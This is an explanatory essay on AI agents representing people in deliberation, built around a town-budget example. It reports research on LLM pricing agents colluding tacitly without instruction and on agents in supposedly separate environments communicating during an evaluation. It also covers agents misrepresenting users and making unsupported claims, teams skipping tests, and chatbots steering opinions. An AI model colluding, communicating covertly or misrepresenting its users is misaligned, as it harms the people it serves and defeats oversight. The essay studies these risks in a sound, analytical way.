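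Agents may also agree too easily when they only have to produce a text. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 deliberations in which AI agents represented simulated people and drafted rules for governing groups of AI agents. Every deliberation ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. To produce real disagreement, the researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. A town would probably learn more by asking agents to divide its $1 million than by asking them for a shared statement about investing in the community.

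### Whose opinion does the agent give?

An agent that knows little about its user will probably fill the gaps with the model's own default view. Low and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone had an average similarity of 0.745. Those written after an interview on the topic were more varied, at 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is".

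Users can also connect agents that they host elsewhere, which may run on other models. Opinions from these agents were no more varied, at 0.747. Agents with longer notes about their user wrote slightly more typical opinions. These comparisons are only suggestive, because just 33 opinions followed a topic interview, compared with 766 written from memory. People who complete an interview may also already have more distinctive views.

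*Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, by Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), models this problem mathematically. On average, an agent expresses the view

λ × (the user's view) + (1 − λ) × (the model's default),

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the user reveals more. Revealing more takes effort, and revealing everything would take infinite effort, so nobody does. The group's decision is the average of what the agents express.

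Suppose Priya wants to spend 90 percent of the town's surplus on roads, Tom wants to spend 30 percent, and the model's default is 50. If neither tells their agent anything, both agents argue for 50 percent and that is the decision. If Priya reveals enough to make λ one half, her agent argues for 70 and the decision moves to 60. Tom is now 30 points from what he wants instead of 20, so he has more reason to brief his own agent. If Tom had wanted 80 percent, Priya's briefing would have moved the decision closer to what he wanted, and he would have had less reason to brief his agent.

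Chen and colleagues conclude that people reveal more when they are on opposite sides of the model's default than when they are on the same side, so conflict improves representation. But if most of the group shares a view that differs from the model's default, that view may be expressed too weakly because everyone leaves the explaining to someone else.

Accurate representation is also hard to define. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) consider an agent a good representative if replacing the person with the agent leaves the participants, on average, as satisfied with the group's decision as they would have been otherwise. The agent doesn't have to use the person's words.

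Researchers trained models on critiques that 1,828 people had written in the Habermas Machine experiments, then tested the models on 462 other people. Each model saw a person's opinion and the draft group statement, and wrote the critique in that person's place. When the trained models' critiques replaced those of a whole group, the revised statement lost little or no predicted support. Models without this training did clearly worse.

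The test can miss agents that misrepresent people with minority views. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator tended to disregard unusual critiques. If it would have ignored a dissenter anyway, an agent that misrepresented the dissenter would not change the result, so it would count as a good representative. The team also used a model to estimate people's satisfaction. It says it built these agents for simulations, not to replace people in real decisions.

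An agent can influence its user's views as well as misreport them. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a parent whose agent asks about a social media ban for under-15s. The parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent has then framed the issue before the deliberation begins, in a private conversation where no rival AI can respond.

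Habermolt's main safeguard is that users can correct anything their agent has written. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one, even though Habermolt emails users every week about the agent action most likely to misrepresent them. Correcting an agent's memory changes what it writes in future but not its past opinions.

Even users who tried to correct their agents sometimes failed. One user objected to an argument for world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent accepted the historical point in its rewrite but still argued for world government, and the user gave up. Other users did soften claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting".

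Low and Duys suspect that people don't check their agents because nothing important depends on the outcome. Users might pay more attention to a vote on their own town's money, but it would be safer to require their approval in advance. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, a report on a workshop in July 2026, describes how the Japanese political party Team Mirai does this. An AI interviews each citizen and drafts a summary, which the party receives only if the citizen confirms that it is right. Requiring approval would catch errors, but not an opinion that the interview had shaped. It would also remove much of the appeal of an agent that can act while its user is busy.

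### One agent each or one for everyone

A group of accurate agents can still make poor decisions together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with five AI models in 77 scenarios where several people needed the same limited resource. Either one agent, the coordinator, served everyone, or each person had a separate agent and the agents could usually message one another. The tasks were practical and had measurable results, such as scheduling appointments, and did not involve political deliberation.

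In the first set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5 as the coordinator, the group achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. With a separate Opus 5 agent for each researcher, it achieved 30 percent when the agents could communicate and 7 percent when they couldn't. With Claude Sonnet 5, the group achieved 32 percent under a coordinator and 12 percent with separate agents that could communicate.

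Part of the problem was that many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66 percent in teams of 4 to 10 percent in teams of 16. Nobody was responsible for deciding which work mattered most, and agents spent much of the budget on jobs that never finished.

In the clinic scenarios, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and an agent had to move a routine appointment to make room for each one. Success meant booking the urgent patient in time and finding a new slot for the displaced patient. The table shows the success rates of two of the models.

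| Model and situation | An agent for each caller | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, all the facts in one call | 71.1 | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, facts spread over several calls | 70.2 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all the facts in one call | 92.8 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, facts spread over several calls | 56.9 | 92.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's team did badly mainly when different calls supplied different facts. A town should expect the same difficulty if one resident's agent has information about the accidents and another's has information about the cost of upkeep. Opus 5's team did about equally well whether or not the facts were spread over several calls, so missing information can't be its main problem. In 80 percent of the cases where it failed a patient whose facts were spread out, at least one agent had all of those facts by the end. The agents often booked a later day rather than move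 someone else's appointment.

In a third set of scenarios, personal assistants placed a group order or booked a trip, and one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Coordinators fulfilled the request about twice as often as teams did. The agents nearly always sent the request to whichever agent placed the order, but that agent had often paid before receiving it. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs, according to an AI judge that the researchers had not checked against human judgement. Such claims would be a serious fault in an agent meant to report what its user thinks.

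Different fixes worked in different tasks. Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, improved results on the computing budget for every team size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams serving four or eight people did better than the coordinator. At the clinic, clearer instructions were enough. The researchers told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's success rate across all clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for its coordinator.

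Putting a lead in charge of payment made almost no difference to the group orders. When the researchers reran Opus 5 teams that had failed, 45.5 percent succeeded with no changes and 47.4 percent succeeded with a lead. 73.1 percent succeeded when the software stopped an agent from paying until it had read its messages.

These comparisons partly reflect the lead's clearer instructions. Its instructions were to put the computing budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's were only to do its best for everyone. With equally clear instructions, the coordinator might have kept its advantage.

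### An arms race over agents

People with opposed interests have another problem, because each side benefits from having a better agent than the other. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that choosing an agent is itself a game, which people play before their agents meet.

In their main example, two parties use AI to negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices and improves its bargaining position. If both use strong models without the tool, the first party's payoff is 3.91 and the second's is 4.23. But each party does better with the cheap model whatever the other does, and a second party using the cheap model always gains by adding the tool. They end up with 3.90 each, less than either would get if both used strong models without the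 tool.

Factions competing for a town's money could be tempted to spend too much on the model, rather than too little as in that example. Suppose winning is worth $100,000 to the supporters of either the roads or the library, and equally good advocates give each side a 50 percent chance. A better advocate costs $15,000 and raises a side's chance to 70 percent if the other side doesn't upgrade. The table shows each side's average payoff in thousands of dollars, with the roads' supporters first.

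| | Library keeps its advocate | Library upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Roads keep their advocate | 50, 50 | 30, 55 |
| Roads upgrade | 55, 30 | 35, 35 |

Each side gains $5,000 by upgrading, whatever the other does. So both upgrade, their chances return to 50 percent, and each is $15,000 worse off than if neither had upgraded.

Real AI agents differ in ways that could start such a race. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 simulated budget deliberations in which they varied the agents' models and instructions, then measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. An agent had more influence if it was instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific amounts, or if it spoke later. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the four other models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. Instructions to argue more analytically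 made no significant difference.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar advantage for better models in a real market. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. For the same item, agents using the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers than agents using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, so demanding more from an agent may not help outside Anthis and colleagues' simulations.

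The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with the stronger model. This might prevent an arms race, since people who don't know they are losing have no reason to upgrade, but they would keep getting worse deals. An organised group like the paving company would be more likely to test several models and choose the best.

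A faction could also send more agents. Low and Duys acknowledge that someone could distort Habermolt's result with several agents, or one that exaggerates their view. The Schulze method protects against split votes, but it doesn't stop one person from voting several times. A town would have to check that each agent belonged to a different resident.

Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a mediator should set rules for which agents the parties can choose. In their contract example, banning the price tool raises the two parties' combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. The second party's payoff falls slightly, from 3.90 to 3.85, so it has a reason to oppose the ban. In data on 13 real models bargaining with one another, restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised the combined payoff by about 11 percent, but only if the mediator also excluded one older Gemini model. With that model allowed,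 both sides might choose it and do worse than with no restriction. Whoever writes the list of permitted agents therefore needs to know a lot about them, and gains a new way to influence the result.

### Who leads the agents?

Many of these remedies put someone back in charge. In the computing task, the lead's brief gave it "the final call", and the other agents were instructed to accept its decisions. This was true even in the version that Paliskara and colleagues call advisory, where the other agents could still change jobs themselves. The instruction to rank by value also described giving someone nothing as a normal outcome. In the town, a lead with that brief could decide to give the rebate nothing, and every resident's agent would be instructed to accept that.

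The lead's power did little harm in the experiment because the researchers had assigned a value to every job and could check the lead's choices against the best possible plan. A town has no such list. Its residents are supposed to decide how much a safer road is worth compared with longer library hours. A coordinator that ranked the projects by value would therefore regain the agenda control that the separate agents were meant to remove.

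Some fixes give a single agent less power than appointing a lead does. Requiring each agent to read its messages before it pays doesn't favour any option, and it worked better on group orders than having a lead. Paliskara and colleagues also tested agents that shared a queue for adding code to a software release. Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities did about as well without a lead as with one, but someone has to set those priorities first. A town could safely let a coordinator deliver messages, keep time and check that every agent had responded, as long as it had no say over which projects came first.

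Even when every participant has an AI agent, it is hard to avoid relying on a single drafter. Anthis and colleagues had 746 people try three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety. On a ten-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 when people themselves joined a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when one AI interviewed them and decided alone. People rated being represented by an agent about as fair as taking part directly. In all three, the same kind of AI, called the Policy Writer, drafted the budget. Anthis and colleagues measured how much each agent influenced the draft, but not how much the result would change with a different Policy Writer.

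Participants may therefore feel well represented while one system still writes the only text they can vote on. The town could keep the Policy Writer but let any large enough group of agents submit a rival budget. The residents themselves would then choose between the budgets. This would let the thirty residents who want a rebate put it on the ballot even if the Policy Writer had left it out.

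## Will rival AIs end up offering the same framing?

Rival drafts widen a town's choice only if they frame the issue differently. Suppose three mediators read the 300 comments and all describe the road repairs as a safer walk to school. The residents then have three drafts but only one frame. The mediators may have converged, meaning they ended up alike without coordinating, because they had similar training or because the town rewards them for the same thing. Or they may have colluded, meaning they coordinated against the residents' interests. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing about another.

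### How often would every mediator miss the same frame?

The thirty residents who want a rebate see the surplus as taxpayers' own money. Suppose each of three mediators has a 40 percent chance of leaving this frame out. If the mediators are independent, the chance that all three omit it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent. Now suppose they act as copies of one another 70 percent of the time and independently otherwise. When they act as copies, they all omit the frame or none does, so the chance that all three omit it is

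0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.064 = 0.299,

or about 30 percent. That is not much better than the 40 percent risk with a single mediator, and adding more mediators barely helps. Ten independent mediators would all omit the frame about once in 10,000 cases. Ten that acted as copies 70 percent of the time would all omit it in 28 percent of cases.

The mistakes of real AIs do overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLMs from seven model families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. Kohli calculated that the nine models provided only about as much information as two independent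 ones.

In the omission example, this correlation equals the share of the time that mediators act as copies. With a correlation of 0.39 instead of 0.7, the chance that all three omit the frame would be about 20 percent. This is a rough guide, because Kohli's task had a majority answer to compare with, which a choice of frames lacks.

### Similar training

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how similar different models' answers are when a request has many good answers. They gave more than 70 models 100 such requests, 50 times each, and used software to score how close the answers were in meaning. On a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning, answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked for a metaphor about time, the most common answer by far was that time is a river.

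Some of this resemblance comes from answering the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues point out that the original study had no human answers for comparison. They found that when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two or three times as often, so the shared request explains only part of the resemblance.

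*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from AI models and people, using 23 models and 390 prompts in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different people. Switching models therefore closed slightly more than half the gap between asking one model twice and asking two people. A town that added a second mediator built on a different model could expect some extra variety, but less than it would get from a second person.

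Deciding which parts of a text matter most is closer to framing. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had 18 models from 11 companies rank the sentences in 120 web documents by importance. They compared the top fifth with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document of 70 sentences, where each reader or model picks 14, two readers shared 4.1 picks, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival companies, shared 8.7.

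Part of the overlap arises because readers and models all favour sentences of certain lengths in certain places. After allowing for this, the two readers shared 0.6 more picks than expected and the two models shared 2.8 more. But these two models were more alike than most, and the median pair's extra agreement was 2.3 times that of two readers. The comparison also exaggerates the difference because it used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights. Treating both the same way roughly halved the gap between the two leading models and the readers.

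The trend is more worrying for anyone who hopes rival mediators will frame issues differently. Two models from 2026 had about three times as much extra agreement with each other as two from 2024. The models' agreement with readers also rose, but it stopped at about the level of agreement between two readers.

Models' mistakes are converging as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy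 alone.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20 percent had none. Some of them may have been poor candidates for every job, but the result resembles the omission example because the firms decided separately and still often excluded the same people.

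Nobody has established exactly why models are so alike. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use overlapping data or train models on other models' output. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) offers some evidence for a shared source. Four models answered questions about 300 writing systems, and their answers were skewed in the same directions on the same features. If each developer's own choices had caused the skew, the directions should have differed between models.

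Models can still differ a great deal on political questions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), researchers asked models from eight developers how they would vote in Swiss referendums. When the questions were in German, five of the models chose yes between 45 and 54 percent of the time, while Grok did so 6 percent of the time, Mistral 17 percent and Llama 65 percent.

### Similar rewards

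Mediators with very different training could still converge if the town rewarded them for the same thing. Suppose 70 of every 100 residents respond best to a draft about safety and 30 to one about taxpayers' money. If two mediators compete and the town pays whichever wins a majority vote, both will write about safety, because a draft about taxpayers' money would lose 70 to 30. When the only issue is how much to spend, the same incentive moves both mediators toward the amount the median resident prefers.

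The town could instead pay each mediator for every resident who picks its draft as their favourite. With enough mediators, this would make a minority frame worth offering. If four mediators all wrote about safety, each would get about 25 votes, so one of them could do better by writing about taxpayers' money and getting 30. Its draft would lose a majority vote against a safety draft, but residents would see the argument.

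### Collusion

The best evidence that LLMs can collude without being told to comes from pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two AI agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales, and could keep notes for itself, but could not communicate with the other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

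The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Under both, the GPT-4 agents typically settled on prices well above the competitive level. When they repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in 2026, the average price was 1.79. The competitive price would have been 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged 1.92.

The agents tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several rounds, and to a rise by raising them. Economists have long argued that firms can keep prices high this way without any agreement, because each expects undercutting to start a price war. Fish and colleagues tested whether this concern affected the agents by replacing their notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set higher prices.

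Mediators could gain in a similar way by not exposing each other's omissions, even though they don't set prices. Suppose both of the town's projects need expensive upkeep and neither of two mediators mentions it. Residents rate both drafts 8 out of 10. If one mediator reveals the cost, residents become warier of both, so its rating falls to 6 and its rival's to 5. A mediator rewarded for its own rating therefore loses by revealing the cost, and both do better if both stay silent.

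Now suppose each mediator's reward is its own rating minus its rival's. If both stay silent, each gets 0, but if only one reveals the cost, it gets 1. These rewards are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain always equals the other's loss. The two mediators can't both gain from a deal, so at least one has no reason to keep to it. The original proposal for AI debate uses zero-sum rewards. X's rewards for AI writers aren't zero-sum, because each writer's quota depends on its own ratings and not on beating anyone else's.

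Zero-sum rewards are not a complete safeguard. If there are three mediators, two can still gain at the third's expense. Someone who owns two mediators may not care which of them wins. Zero-sum rewards also don't prevent convergence, since two mediators competing for the same majority would both still write about safety.

AIs can also avoid competing by dividing up a market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two AI firms sold the same two products. Without communicating, each withdrew from the product the other could make more cheaply. Two AI advocates might similarly leave each other's strongest issues alone. But Riker's dominance principle predicts the same behaviour from advocates who are doing their best to win, so the pattern alone would not prove collusion.

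### Telling the causes apart

The AI drafts may be alike only because most of the comments were about the same thing. To check this, the town could ask several people to write drafts from the same comments without seeing one another's work. If the AI drafts are no more alike than the human ones, the comments may be enough to explain the similarity. If they are more alike, three tests would help identify the cause.

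| Cause | Each AI drafts alone, with no contest | The town changes the reward | One rival breaks the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training | Drafts stay alike | Drafts stay alike | The others carry on as before |
| Similar rewards | Drafts differ more | Framing follows the new reward | The others copy it only if it wins more approval |
| Collusion | Drafts differ more | Drafts differ more if the AIs can no longer gain together | The others retaliate, then may return to the old pattern |

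The last test is easier to run on AIs than on people, because researchers can reset a contest to an earlier point, replace one draft with a version that reveals the upkeep costs, and run the contest again. Fish and colleagues used this method when they changed their agents' notes. Even if the AIs did not retaliate, they could still be colluding, because similar models might all stay silent about the costs without threatening one another. Asking the models does not help either: when Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not.

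### Keeping rivals different

Using mediators from different developers is the most obvious remedy, but its effect is modest. Kim and colleagues found that, after accounting for accuracy, having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points in one dataset and 7 in another. A town would do better to test mediators on a set of old comments and choose those that handle the comments most differently, rather than choosing by developer.

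Lee tested whether mixing models from different developers prevents high prices, using inexpensive models from four developers in markets with four firms. Firms in markets with only Claude agents earned 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, and those in markets with only Gemini agents earned 72 percent. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Only the markets with one agent from each of the four developers were significantly less collusive than the average uniform market.

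Telling the mediators not to collude may not work. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which such a ban did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. The town could also make coordination harder by having the mediators draft at the same time, as the debaters did in some of Carro and colleagues' experiments, and by not showing them each other's past drafts. It would have to check that the separation worked. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that AI agents in supposedly separate environments had communicated during an evaluation in July 2026.

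Better instructions can reduce convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied. The most useful thing to add to an AI advocate's prompt is probably the faction's own words. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) asked seven models how much eight political parties emphasized ten issues, and found that the models could rank the parties but not place them accurately. An advocate working from general knowledge might similarly know that the rebate's supporters care about taxes, but not how much road repair they would accept as a compromise. Agents on Habermolt also wrote more varied opinions when they had interviewed their users about the topic.

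The wording of a prompt can also pull models towards one side. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models and found that they tended to move towards the political position whose preferred terms appeared in the question, though the effect varied by model and topic. This is useful for an advocate that is supposed to take its faction's side, but a question written in one faction's language could tilt all the rival mediators at once. The town could have each faction write its own version of the question and give each mediator a different one.

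Human-written briefs should add more variety, because readers agree with each other much less than models do about what matters in a text. Someone from each faction could list the points they most wanted a draft to include. They would have to do this before any AI wrote one, since a person who had already read an AI's summary might repeat its frame.

Giving mediators separate evidence would help if they were missing facts. One could study accident records while another interviewed library users, and they would probably notice different things. Splitting up the comments would help less, and no mediator would see all of them. If each of three mediators received a random 100 of the 300 comments, each would see about ten requests for a rebate, but they could still leave the rebate out if they shared a tendency to overlook such requests.

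Even if the drafts vary, an AI that narrows them down before residents see them might remove an unusual one. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

Having the AIs criticise one another is less reliable than it sounds. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AIs with teams of nine on tasks that included building software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single AI's. Reviewing each other's work did not reliably close such gaps, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software or to fix the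 problems they found.

The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and give the whole team a written safety specification. The teams were cooperating copies of one model, and rivals would have more reason to look for each other's faults. But rivals with similar training may share the same blind spots, and each may assume that a missing frame is somebody else's responsibility. The town could make one critic responsible for checking every draft against a written list of the frames in the comments. Whoever wrote that list would gain some power over the framing, so residents would need to be able to add to it.

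## What does competition cost the people who must decide?

Even if no weak frame backfires and all the agents coordinate, rival AIs may still push factions further apart, and they give everyone more to read.

### Can an advocate harden its own side's views?

People who lean the same way often become more extreme after talking among themselves, which psychologists call group polarization. One explanation is that a group that favours road repairs will mostly mention arguments for them, so its members hear new reasons for what they already thought and few against it. Another is social comparison, in which people notice what the rest of the group thinks and move towards it, to be liked or because they assume the others are right.

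An AI advocate that talks privately with its faction could strengthen both effects. A resident who came with one reason to repair the roads might leave with ten. If the advocate also reports that most of the faction wants to spend the whole $1 million on roads, someone who would have settled for $600,000 may feel at odds with the group. Collina and colleagues showed that private conversations can give AIs more reason to reveal facts, but residents in those conversations don't hear the other side's arguments.

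*Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, describes a small 2026 experiment that tested whether an AI could interrupt this process. Sixteen master's students, in groups of four, discussed two disputed Dutch climate policies for 15 minutes each. Every two and a half minutes, the chat froze while an AI posted a message. For one policy, a "deliberative" AI used profiles from a survey of more than 12,000 people to identify a viewpoint missing from the conversation, then argued for it with evidence. For the other, a "supportive" AI summarised the discussion, looked for common ground and suggested a compromise.

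With the deliberative AI, most groups' average opinion became more moderate. With the supportive AI, two of the four groups became more extreme. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. The supportive AI did not argue for either side, so it was more like a mediator than an advocate. If a group already leans one way, its common ground probably lies on that side, and an AI that looks for common ground may reinforce the group's leaning.

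The students rated the deliberative AI higher for balancing the arguments (a mean of 5.17 versus 3.98) and for reducing the pressure to conform (4.50 versus 3.86). The smaller difference for conformity makes sense, since an invented persona can supply arguments but isn't a colleague whose approval anyone needs. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not conclusive. They had only four groups, and none held a discussion without an AI.

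A much larger experiment suggests that arguing with an opposing AI doesn't usually make people dig in. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (2026), Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues had 469 Americans argue with GPT-5.1 about a political issue such as postal voting, while another 58 wrote an essay alone. Some had to argue for their own view and others against it, and the AI always opposed the side they were assigned. Each conversation was either an adversarial debate, in which the AI tried to win, or a collaborative discussion, in which it looked for common ground.

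The researchers measured the gap between how people rated those who agreed with them and those who disagreed. Among people defending their own view, the gap narrowed by 0.34 standard deviations after an adversarial debate with an AI and by 0.27 after a collaborative discussion, a difference that was not significant. The researchers had expected debate to backfire for this group. Among people arguing against their own view, the gap narrowed more after discussion than after debate.

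When people argued against their own view, the AI defended what they really believed, so these conversations are the closest test of an advocate for one's own side. Afterwards, they reported understanding the other side's perspective about half a standard deviation less well than people who had argued against their own view in an essay. Zhu and colleagues suspect that hearing a fluent AI defend what they believed discouraged people from reconsidering it. This is a reason to worry about AI advocates, although the essay groups were small and a resident would not normally argue against their own advocate.

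The improvement in how people saw their opponents had disappeared by the second session, two weeks later. People discussed a new issue in that session, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement lasted for the original issue.

### A chatbot that pulls everyone to the middle

A town worried about polarization might prefer a single AI that moves people closer together. Walter (2025), of the German economic research institute ZEW, tested such an AI in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* on 811 Americans with opinions about US support for Ukraine. They answered on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter excluded people who had already chosen the midpoint, 4, which meant keeping support at its current level.

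Each person could then talk to a chatbot for six minutes. One chatbot used fact-checked arguments to persuade people to choose 4. The control chatbot had instructions to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinion.

Compared with the control, the persuasive chatbot moved people about 0.4 points closer to the midpoint. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank from 1.86 to 1.58 points. A significant effect remained a month later, although the vast majority of people in both groups did not change their answer after the conversation.

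The control group's results are mildly reassuring about advocates that agree with their users. Six minutes of validation did not widen the gap between liberals and conservatives. A faction that worked with its advocate for weeks might respond differently.

But the persuasive chatbot was also a single system steering people towards an answer that someone else had chosen. Walter treats the midpoint as a natural, neutral reference point, but acknowledges that people who want less polarization stop agreeing once someone names a particular position. In this case the neutral position was also the existing policy.

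The midpoint also depends on the scale. If the town asks how much to spend on roads, from nothing to $1 million, the midpoint is $500,000, but it drops to $300,000 if the scale stops at $600,000. A mediator that wrote the scale and then moved everyone to the middle would control the agenda and much of the outcome. Walter warns that partisans or foreign adversaries could use the same techniques to manipulate people.

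In a second experiment, on immigration, people who read a page of arguments for each side moved towards the middle about as much as people who talked to the chatbot. Walter had chosen those arguments too, but a town could let rival advocates write the page. Residents would then see both cases without an AI deciding which position they should move towards.

### When persuasion damages trust

Competition between persuasive AIs could also make people stop listening to the other side. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, discusses a version of this problem in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. He hopes people can leave competition for money and power to their AI systems while they work out for themselves what they want. But persuasion is part of both deliberation and competition, because people need to hear one another's arguments to deliberate well, and the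 same conversations give them a chance to manipulate each other.

One commenter on the post worried that persuasion could become powerful enough to block deliberation. If Alice can't tell whether Bob's AI is arguing in good faith, she may stop listening to it. Small groups whose members trust each other could still deliberate, but they couldn't convince outsiders of what they learned.

Ignoring the other side could even be reasonable. Suppose a resident thinks the library has a 50 percent chance of being the better project. If its advocate can produce a convincing case 90 percent of the time when the library is better and 30 percent of the time when it isn't, hearing such a case should raise the resident's estimate to 75 percent. If a more persuasive AI can produce one 90 percent of the time either way, the estimate should stay at 50 percent, even when the argument is sound.

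Christiano replies that people may not need absolute trust. He imagines automated systems that read each message first and tell the recipient what effect it is meant to have. He also suggests that people could agree to avoid certain kinds of manipulation, or deliberate separately for a long time before meeting again. He expects the problem to be messy and isn't sure it has a clean solution.

I think automated screening would help against crude manipulation, but it would also give a resident's own AI a new way to frame the choice. If the advocate for the roads labels every argument for the library as manipulative, its users may never consider one. Deliberating separately has a similar drawback, because each faction would hear only its own arguments.

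In the same discussion, Wei Dai argued that competition may keep deliberation sound. Good standards of reasoning spread partly because societies that adopted them did better than others, and without that pressure people might drift into bad ideas and stay there. Dai thought humanity could lose more than half of its potential future value through poor deliberation. Christiano guessed a loss of 10 percent from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 percent from harder failures. He thought competition would prevent perhaps half of the first loss but little of the second. These are rough guesses about the whole future of civilisation rather than a decision like a town budget, but they show why someone who fears an arms race in persuasion might still want to keep competition.

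Experiments so far don't show trust collapsing. In the study by He and colleagues, people still took account of fact-checks from a chatbot on the other political side. Walter found that people trusted the persuasive chatbot less than the validating one, but the persuasive one still changed some minds. But these encounters were short, and people might become more suspicious after years of hearing from skilled AI advocates.

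Evidence that residents can check for themselves would reduce the problem. A resident who distrusts the library's advocate can still look up how many children use the library.

### How many statements can people compare?

Even residents who trust every advocate have limited time. If five advocates each offer four statements, there are 20 statements and 190 possible pairs (20 × 19 / 2). At ten seconds a pair, comparing them all would take more than half an hour. People can rate or rank statements without comparing every pair, but they still have to read all 20.

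The best-known evidence that too many options can put people off comes from the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. In 2000, they reported an experiment in which a grocery store table displayed either 6 or 24 exotic jams. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3 percent of those who saw it bought a jam, compared with 30 percent of those who saw the smaller one. In another experiment, people who chose from 30 chocolates rated their satisfaction with their choice at 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for people who chose from 6.

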